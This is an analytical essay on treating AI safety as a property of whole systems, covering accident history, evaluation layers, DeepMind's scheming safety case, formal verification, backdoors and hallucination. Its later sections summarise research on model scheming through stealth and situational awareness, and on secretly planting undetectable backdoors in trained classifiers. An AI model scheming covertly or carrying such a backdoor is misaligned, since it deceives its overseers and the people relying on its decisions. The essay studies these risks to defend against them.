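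Leveson calls safety an emergent property, which means that it has a simple description for the whole system but no equivalent for the parts. For example, "The engines must keep running until the lander is on the ground" is a clear rule for a spacecraft but makes no sense for a footpad sensor.

An engineer who tested the lander's software against its specification would have passed it, and would have found the fault only by asking how the legs affect the sensors. The anti-theft device in the hire cars had the same kind of fault. A defender of component testing could still call the lander's software a faulty part because it should have ignored signals sent before touchdown, and that fairly describes the repair.

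People and timetables can also combine in this way. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the bow doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, who normally stayed to check them, had gone up to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule. The captain could not see the doors from there, and no indicator light showed whether they were open. The crew had filled the forward tanks to lower the bow because the ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit the ship. The car deck had no partitions, so the water that came in ran to one side as the ferry turned. Leveson says that the people making decisions about the ship, the harbour and the schedule each acted reliably on the information they had. That description is too generous to the crew member who was asleep, but a cheap indicator light in the wheelhouse would probably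 have saved the ship despite his mistake.

Researchers who accept this view disagree about how far accidents can be prevented. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another quickly, and that extra safety devices only add complications. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that Perrow considered only one remedy, adding backups. Designers can also remove a hazard or keep parts from affecting one another, as air traffic controllers do by leaving wide gaps between aircraft. They can also limit the harm from an accident without predicting every possible cause, as when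 they equip a ship with lifeboats.

AI developers also choose between adding a backup and removing a hazard. A second model that checks an agent's commands is a backup, but it may share the agent's blind spots. Not giving the agent the password to a company's payment system removes the hazard, as long as the agent can't get the password another way.

### Challenger, the 737 MAX and a healthcare algorithm

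Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book that held carmakers responsible for injuries they had blamed on drivers. AUC is a common score for classifiers that sort items into two groups, such as harmful and harmless emails. It is the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. For the phishing emails it would be 0.5, no better than a coin toss. Kroll and colleagues also object to relying on high scores, because a more accurate classifier can make a harmful surveillance programme more effective.

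The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed, but the launch went ahead because of pressure at NASA and its contractor. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the underlying pattern the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a fault as normal when it does no visible harm at first.

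Boeing added a system to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down, and argued to regulators that the system's record on a military tanker was enough evidence. The tanker's version compared two sensors, but the airliner's relied on one. Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences, and two crashes killed 346 people.

These disasters support a slightly different lesson from Leveson's. A seal did fail on Challenger, and false sensor readings triggered the system on both 737s. Engineers who studied the seal gave the right warning, but they lacked the power to stop the launch. An AI company can have the same problem. Kroll and colleagues ask what use a security audit is if managers routinely release products that fail it.

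Their healthcare example is closer to the lander. Developers in the United States built a model to decide which high-risk patients should get extra care, and used each patient's past costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed this. The analyst had to know something about American healthcare to find the problem, but the obvious fix was to train the model to predict illness instead.

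It is hard to see what evidence would count against the broader claim. Kroll and colleagues trace disasters to rushed work, poor incentives and managers who don't want bad news, and most large companies have some of each. To show how much these factors matter, researchers would need to compare organisations that had accidents with similar ones that did not. Dulac and colleagues ask their own opponents for a similar comparison, of accident rates for the same activity over the same operating time. Trist's comparison of two coal faces came closer to that standard than most writing on AI does. Kroll and colleagues admit that there is little research on whether documenting AI systems makes them safer, and they leave open whether Leveson's methods will work for AI.

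Kroll and colleagues are less cautious about catastrophe. They reject questions of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself or from hypothetical inventions, especially when such questions distract from existing systems. Their approach implies that no model can cause a loss without some connection to the world, but a model's own tendencies still matter, because a component that takes unexpected actions is a hazard in any system that lets it act. They themselves list "limited imagination around what could go wrong" among the reasons that organisations underestimate risk. The July 2026 cyber test, in which agents reached real people, gives some evidence on this, and a later section examines it.

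### How wide to draw the boundary

If looking at the model alone is too narrow, analysts need a way to tell what they have left out. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues name five mistakes computer scientists make when they try to build fairness into a program, and their warnings also apply to safety.

The "framing trap" is to leave out part of the system that determines the result. For instance, a program that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending may be accurate, but its effect depends on what judges do with the scores. The "portability trap" is to assume that what worked in one setting will work in another, as Boeing did with the tanker. The "formalism trap" is to replace a contested idea such as fairness with a single formula. The "ripple effect trap" is to overlook how people change their behaviour once the technology arrives,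 and the "solutionism trap" is to forget that the best answer may involve no technology.

Many researchers on the mathematical side now accept that safety depends on context. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports that computer scientists and engineers at a workshop agreed on this, many of them specialists in control theory or in proving properties of programs. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory, but in the home of a person who needs assistance, the spill could cause a fall.

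An analyst who treats safety as a property of the whole system still has to decide where that system ends. The analysis could extend from the home to its floor, the floor's manufacturer and the manufacturer's shareholders. Leveson and Thomas's rule of including whatever the designers can partly control sets a workable limit for a hazard analysis. The rule suits a company better than a regulator, which can control much more.

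### One fake photograph, three kinds of test

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) applies this idea to testing. It proposes evaluating AI at three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. One incident it lists, from 2023, shows how the layers differ. An AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market fell briefly.

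At the capability layer, testers examine the AI system and its parts. They could ask an image generator for a hundred pictures of explosions at famous buildings, then count how many look real and how many requests the filters block. This would show whether someone could make such a picture, but not whether anybody would believe it.

Testers need people for that, so at the human interaction layer they might show volunteers the picture, with and without a label saying that AI made it, and ask what they think happened. The format also matters. Weidinger and colleagues cite a study in which people believed false stories more readily as video than as text.

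The systemic layer covers what happens when many people and institutions respond to one another. The questions here are whether newsrooms check a picture before reporting it, how quickly an authority can deny it, and how many traders act in the meantime. No experiment with individual volunteers could measure a fall in the stock market. If such pictures became common, people might also start to doubt real photographs, a harm that no single picture would cause on its own.

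In the formula, capability tests estimate p, and studies of users help estimate D and H. Systemic studies also test for effects that adding up separate uses would miss. A good result at one layer can't make up for a missing result at another. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023 and found many gaps. Most of the evaluations tested capabilities, and three-quarters tested only text. Four covered audio and none covered video.

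Part of the reason is probably that capability tests are easier to run. A developer can run one overnight and repeat it on the next model. Systemic effects may not appear until millions of people use the product, when it is much harder to withdraw.

### Models as relatives of markets and libraries

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) widens the system further to include the people whose work went into the model. It compares large models with markets, bureaucracies and libraries. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know, loses most of the detail, and lets strangers coordinate. A language model does something similar with text. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's replies. In a later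 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi add that researchers with access to the model and its data can trace some outputs to individual source texts.

The comparison suggests harms that would not be visible in any single conversation. Models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their data, so heavy use might make a culture more uniform. Model owners might also profit at the expense of the people who produce the information. Earlier societies responded to such problems with new institutions, including libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks.

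Farrell and colleagues also say that large models are not intelligent agents and that making them bigger will not change this, but comparing models to social technologies doesn't establish that. A bureaucracy is a social technology, and it can pursue a target that few of its staff would have chosen. Developers now give models tools and goals and let them act over many steps. Even if these systems have much in common with a library catalogue, an analyst has to ask what they tend to do.

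### Who answers for a model's judgement

If a model carries other people's judgement, somebody should be accountable when it goes wrong. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that AI companies' safety frameworks, and the laws based on them, judge only the model. He draws on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who described a speed bump as an engineer's instruction to slow down that keeps working after the engineer has left. In the same way, people shape a model's behaviour when they write its training data, rank its replies and draft its guiding principles, and others choose the test thresholds that determine its safeguards. When a model "goes rogue", it has broken a limit that people set, in a situation they did not foresee.

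Singhal says these frameworks provide something closer to security than to safety. Security means keeping a system within rules that its owner wrote. Safety, as the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it, means freedom from intolerable risk, and society's values determine what is tolerable. A developer that sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards sufficient has shown only that the model stays within the developer's rules. Singhal considers the objection that the frameworks already assess deployment risks and assign responsibility within the company. He accepts this as a starting point but replies that the developer still decides which risks the public should tolerate.

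The insecure-code experiments that Singhal cites show how hard it can be to trace a model's judgement to its sources. The 6,000 examples contained no argument for enslaving humanity, so tracing the model's answer in favour of it would lead to people who never held that view. Singhal grants that training sometimes produces behaviour that no contributor anticipated. It is easier to identify who chose the data, who saw the test results and who approved the release.

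A long list of contributors can also leave nobody responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that on their view the question of responsibility for misuse is "extremely messy". Companies can take advantage of this by blaming whoever was closest to the harm. In 2018 an Uber car in self-driving mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the pedestrian. Kroll and colleagues call a person in the driver's position a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Singhal thinks AI companies have reversed this, so that the machine absorbs the blame and protects the people.

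Kroll and colleagues propose giving many people the job of looking for danger while making it clear who decides. They point to how large internet companies keep their services running. A team agrees in advance how much downtime it will accept. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the team has used up this "error budget", the company can delay new features, and an executive who overrides the rule has to account for it afterwards. The method works partly because downtime costs the company money. Harm to outsiders may cost it nothing, so Kroll and colleagues look to regulation to address that harm. Singhal would require developers that keep their methods closed to prove that their model did not cause a reported harm.

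### A safety case with no description of the system

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances. It used test results to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

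Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing DeepMind's argument and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised the argument's clarity and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests, but they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. The distinction matters because a model that only answers questions in a chat window has far fewer ways to do damage than one that can change a company's code.

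The setting was just as unclear. DeepMind said the case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify which teams would use the model, for what, or who would supervise them. If the phrase meant all of Google, it covered about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Gmail. Weidinger and colleagues at the same company had asked for this kind of context two years earlier.

The gap affected DeepMind's argument that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm because people under ordinary oversight cannot cause it. The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike incident exceeded the reviewers' own threshold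 for severe harm, which was $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. DeepMind could answer that Google supervises its staff more closely than CrowdStrike did, but it would first have to describe that supervision.

The reviewers found gaps in an argument but did not find a danger at Google. They had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on a release or had written it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard required for a release. By that standard, they found the stealth tests moderately good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, and weak evidence that the model would lack it in actual use.

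## Trying to prove that an AI system is safe

DeepMind's stealth tests could only show how Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved on the tasks DeepMind had designed. A proof can also cover cases nobody has tried. Pythagoras's theorem, for example, holds for every right-angled triangle, including those nobody has measured. If a model is a function, mathematicians should be able to prove theorems about it, including what it will never do. Proving such theorems is the most ambitious use of the mathematical view, and a British public agency has committed £59 million to a version of it.

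### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

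Their alternative has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines, in the same terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose a neural network controls the pump on a water tank. At the start of each minute, it reads the water level and turns the pump on or off for that minute. The world model is that inflow adds at most 4 cm to the water level each minute and that the pump, when on, removes 6 cm a minute. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100 cm.

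The verifier first checks that the network switches the pump on at every reading of 90 cm or more. If the level is below 90 cm, the water rises by at most 4 cm, even if the pump stays off, so it stays below 94 cm. If the level is between 90 and 94 cm, the pump is on and the water falls by at least 2 cm. A tank that starts below 90 cm therefore never reaches 94 cm.

This check covers every possible pattern of inflow, and nobody has to understand how the network makes its decisions. If the network fails the check, an engineer can put a simple program between it and the pump that switches the pump on at 90 cm, whatever the network outputs.

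But the proof depends on the figure of 4 cm. In a storm that brings in 8 cm a minute, the tank overflows with the pump running, although the proof contains no mistake. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps will meet its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the inflow figure is wrong for one minute in a million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the guarantee is 0.999999^525,600, or about 59%. The real chance of avoiding a flood is probably higher, since a brief surge needn't cause one, but the proof supports only 59%. An error rate of one in a billion would raise the guarantee to 99.95%. The engineer has to estimate the error rate from rainfall records.

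### Where society enters the proof

Specifications are harder to write for a chatbot. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that it must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the recipient, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Checking a rule against advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

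According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. The paper suggests describing people by a set of possible actions and proving that the system is safe whichever they choose. In the tank example, visitors might empty buckets into the water, adding up to 1 cm a minute. The engineer doesn't have to predict whether they will, because the proof assumes an inflow of 5 cm a minute instead of 4 and shows that the water stays below 95 cm.

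This works because a bucket can hold only so much. Someone who reads medical advice could do almost anything with it, and if the set of possible reactions includes everything, then every answer fails, even "see a doctor". Somebody has to rule out some reactions, which takes evidence about people. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A commenter on the post asked how anyone would produce a "sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a set certain to contain everything people might do.

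Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) accepted early on that a proof would need a description of society. In *Mathematics for Safe AI* (November 2023), its programme director, Dalrymple, based the agency's work on the belief that researchers will eventually build models that capture "the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing". Social affordances are actions that other people and institutions make possible, such as returning faulty goods or joining a strike.

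The specification also depends on social decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to encode "societal risk criteria", which the public should ideally decide through deliberation. In the tank example, a theorem can put an upper bound on the chance of a flood, but the people who live below the tank have to decide what chance is acceptable.

### What became of ARIA's programme

ARIA began its Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a specification before anything acts on them.

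In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary progress would soon supply many of the abilities the money was meant to develop.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Those projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". People can use an openly available model without going through a gatekeeper, so the gatekeeper can't protect anyone from it.

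Ammann replaced Dalrymple, who became an adviser, as director. Her plan moves the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs, starting with cybersecurity. In it, she concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. In August 2026 ARIA moved the work into a wider research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere, which keeps the full remit of *Mathematics for Safe AI*. The move affected no active funding. ARIA now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team then attacks the software. The programme is due to end in 2027.

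In 2024 ARIA wanted guarantees about AI systems acting in the world. It says its conviction hasn't changed, but most of the current work uses AI to write ordinary software and prove that it meets its specification. That specification can often be about inputs and outputs, and needs much less sociology. A good precedent is an American military research programme in which formally verified components running on real systems, such as a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attack by testers. The components included the core of an operating system.

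None of this shows that the original goal was impossible, since ARIA's reasons were the speed of AI progress and the state of politics, not a failed proof. But Dalrymple had conceded in 2023 that verifying "fully general AI may be impossible".

### What researchers have proved about real networks

Some of the best-known theorems about trained networks concern image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to see. A robustness certificate guarantees that no change below a given size will alter the label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) obtains certificates by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking the most common label. A small change to the picture can alter the labels of only a limited share of the noisy copies. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and at least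 84% of the copies get the same label, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the most common label.

"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" certified correct labels for 49% of the test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, against any change smaller than 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical input has about 150,000 colour values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly alters each one by about 0.0013, a third of one brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph. The certificate doesn't cover turning the picture slightly, and it holds with high probability rather than with certainty because it rests on a sample of noisy copies of the picture.

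Dalrymple reported that by 2023 formal methods had been applied to networks with more than 100 million parameters. A network with 100 million parameters is less than a thousandth of the size of GPT-3.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove how accurate a network is across all its possible inputs. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. A computer can test all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. This proves an average accuracy of 99.92%, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Adding a fifth number to the input would multiply the work by about 80.

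To find shorter proofs, the researchers used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reconstruct a network's learned procedure from its weights. They found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 30 and 31 and the others are much smaller, 31 gets more than three-quarters of the attention. A proof that relies on this explanation can handle inputs in groups instead of trying each one.

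| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use a fuller account of what the parts do | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks were the same in all three rows. The guarantee fell because the account leaves out many small, irregular effects, and a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. Suppose that each of ten parts of a network can shift a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. In practice the shifts mostly cancel out, but the proof has to allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.8, the proof fails even though the network almost always gets the answer right. Gross and colleagues name the build-up of such errors as a key obstacle, and their networks had only one layer, while large language models have dozens.

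*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues that uses the method. The paper presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, because a more faithful explanation gives a shorter proof or a better guarantee. Grading explanations is useful to interpretability researchers, but it is a more modest aim than guaranteeing safety.

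Like the probability bound Dullien wants, the theorem needs a prompt distribution. Gross and colleagues assumed that every list of four numbers was equally likely. Their method works with other distributions, but for a public chatbot, someone would first have to find out what people type.

### Backdoors that an inspector can't find

So far, we have assumed that the people who trained the network were honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The program is as accurate as the company promised, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the program approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

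If the bank can only submit applications and look at the decisions, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier, and the bank has no feasible way to find even one application on which the original and altered programs give different decisions. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which much of the internet also relies on.

If the bank also has the weights and the training data, the result covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems, including some about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The company can follow the agreed training method, use honest data, and tamper only with the random numbers used in training.

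This second result doesn't cover the large networks behind chatbots, but where it does apply, it limits proofs as well as tests. Suppose a fast program could certify honestly trained models as robust and never certified a model that wasn't. It would have to reject every model with a backdoor, because a slight change to any input can flip that model's answer. The program could then be used to detect backdoors, which the theorem rules out. So any fast certifier that never certifies a non-robust model must also reject nearly all the honestly trained models the theorem covers.

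Some of the protections that Goldwasser and colleagues discuss depend on how the bank deals with the company. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, or take them from several providers that are unlikely all to be dishonest, and demand proof that the training followed the agreed method. This is harder when the bank is also paying for the company's expertise and so has no agreed method to check. Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, since those built on digital signatures can survive it. Adding noise to each application can work, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are. A record of who trained the model and who supervised the training could therefore give the bank information that it couldn't get from any feasible study of the weights.

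### The search for a better theory

A more general theory of what networks learn might make longer and stronger proofs possible. Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute that September to look for such a theory. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the institute has US$10 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. Tsimerman has also taken leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

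Tsimerman told Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence", and that mathematicians are comfortable working on problems without known answers. He wants to know how to use the "pile of numbers" inside a network to find out what it has learned and how it makes decisions. In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, published in *TIME* that November, Tsimerman (2026) called mathematics critical to understanding a technology's foundations precisely and rigorously.

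This is a case for better theory, with no promise that it will lead to a proof of safety. Tsimerman doesn't offer mathematics as a substitute for institutions. In *AI Safety and Mathematics*, the summary of a talk, he says that cybersecurity and policy also pose deep questions, and that directing a superintelligent system would be extremely complicated even if people got both right. The institute's first full research semester starts in January 2027, so it has no results to judge yet.

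To support proofs about chatbots, a new theory would probably have to leave far less unexplained than Gross and colleagues did in single-layer networks. This is because the errors a proof must allow for build up from one part of a network to the next.

### The critics and the replies

Ammann's post names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive critics of guaranteed safe AI. Dickson objects to the world model. A proof about physical events needs rules for how things behave and accurate data about their initial state. Chemistry and biology lack a complete set of these rules, and even with them, nobody could collect enough data about a living body or a city.

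In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that about 40% of RNA is "just unknown", and that some proposals would require what amounts to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think this can replace safety work on generally capable AI, partly because developers who gave up such AI would lose out to those who kept it.

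Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection about complexity and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model gives a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This holds as long as the modellers know how uncertain they are. The engineer with the water tank can attach a probability to heavy rain, but not to a cause of flooding nobody has thought of.

They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated plans, this would show that the world is predictable enough to model. But I don't find attack and defence symmetrical in their own examples, because an adversary needs only one dangerous input that the testers missed.

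 The adversary can also change plans along the way, while the verifier's model has to cover everything that could go wrong.

The best reply from advocates of safety proofs is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing, where a regulator can challenge them. A company that relies on tests also assumes that users will behave roughly as its testers did, but it may never have to defend that assumption.

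### Which parts of a safety claim a proof can carry

The dispute about biology is partly about which claim needs proving. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with easier targets, such as DNA synthesisers (machines that make DNA to order) that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". Elsewhere they describe a more ambitious system that would reject any sequence someone could use to make a harmful substance.

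If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list with an exact rule for what counts as a match, programmers could prove, without knowing any biology, that the software refuses every matching order. The proof would cover orders nobody has thought of placing, which no amount of testing could do.

Whether the machine runs that software depends partly on its hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. The researchers propose proofs for the hardware too, based on the laws of physics, but someone would still have to check that the machine in the laboratory matches the design.

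Biologists have to judge whether the list contains every dangerous sequence, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies in full here. The law and the market determine whether a customer could buy from a manufacturer that doesn't screen orders. Software can also meet a specification that leaves out something important, as it did on the Mars Polar Lander, where safety depended on how the parts worked together.

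Ammann expects AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and says that trust will then depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit. A regulator who received a flawless proof for the DNA synthesiser would still need a biologist to review the list and an inspector to visit the laboratory.

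## Why language models state falsehoods: a theorem and a scoring rule

Mathematicians can also prove that a model will make mistakes. In May 2025, researchers including Adam Kalai of OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

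Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that pretraining leads to errors about facts that follow no pattern. They also argue that later training fails to remove these errors because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

### From writing statements to sorting them

The proof replaces a hard question, how often a model writes falsehoods, with an easier one about sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the kind of text the model was trained on and half drawn at random from all the plausible false ones. The task is to decide which are valid. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Kalai and colleagues count a statement as "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible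 false statements. They prove that:

**err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ**

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_iiv is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). |V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model's output and real text are above the threshold.

Suppose a town has 1,000 people and every statement has the form "this person's birthday is on that date". There are 1,000 true statements, all equally common in real text, and 364,000 false ones. A language model has learned 800 of the birthdays. It has learned the names of the other 200 people but not their birthdays, so for each of them it assigns equal probability to all 365 dates.

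The model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to each birthday it has learned. It assigns 1 in 365,000 to each statement about the other 200 people, just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so it classifies all of those statements as invalid. It is wrong about the 200 true ones, which make up a fifth of the true half of the pile, or a tenth of the whole. Both the model's output and real text are above the threshold 80% of the time, so δ is zero. By the theorem, at least 0.2 − 0.003, or 19.7%, of the model's statements are false. A direct count gives 19.9%, because a fifth of its statements are about those 200 people and 364 in 365 of these are wrong.

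The model could avoid every error by writing "I don't know" for those 200 people. The theorem allows this because "I don't know" would then make up 20% of the model's output but none of the real text, so δ would rise to 0.2 and the guaranteed error rate would fall to zero. But pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something that appears in real text. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its training penalty, so successful pretraining should leave δ small. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 fit this. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

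### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can count the birthdays missing from a real training set, but we can estimate their share of new mentions with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the data contain 100 million mentions of birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we set aside one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining data don't include that person's birthday. So the next mention we come across has about a 20% chance of being new to the model.

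For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability:

**err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

Here s is the share of mentions that are the only one of their kind, N is the number of mentions, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With 100 million mentions, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With only 10,000 mentions, the term containing N is about 0.9, which makes the bound negative, so the theorem no longer guarantees any minimum error rate.

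The model could memorise all 20 million of the one-off facts and the bound would still hold, because the errors are about people whose birthdays it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between one-off facts, calibration and errors.

The result assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods. Real training data do, so real models may have higher error rates. It also assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, which is roughly true of birthdays but not of spelling, and that there is only one way to write each answer. Finally, it assumes that questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training data, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. The prompt distribution matters here too, because a model that is nearly always right about celebrities' birthdays could be wrong most of the time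 on a family-history website.

*Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind an earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. One form of the bound in that version gives no information once the training data grow too large relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one makes a further assumption about probabilities. The paper also adds new lower bounds.

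Some falsehoods have other causes. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 across ten trials, although the question contains all the information needed. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets it right. Models are also notorious for inventing references, even though few publications should be one-off facts, since they tend to be mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

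The theorem also applies only to models that have been pretrained but not post-trained. A program that answered questions only when it could use a stored list of answers or a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle teach a language model to do something similar, so the theorem can't explain why finished products still state falsehoods.

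### One point for a lucky guess

Suppose a model is 10% sure of an answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess earns 0.1 points on average. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses earns about 100 points and states about 900 falsehoods.

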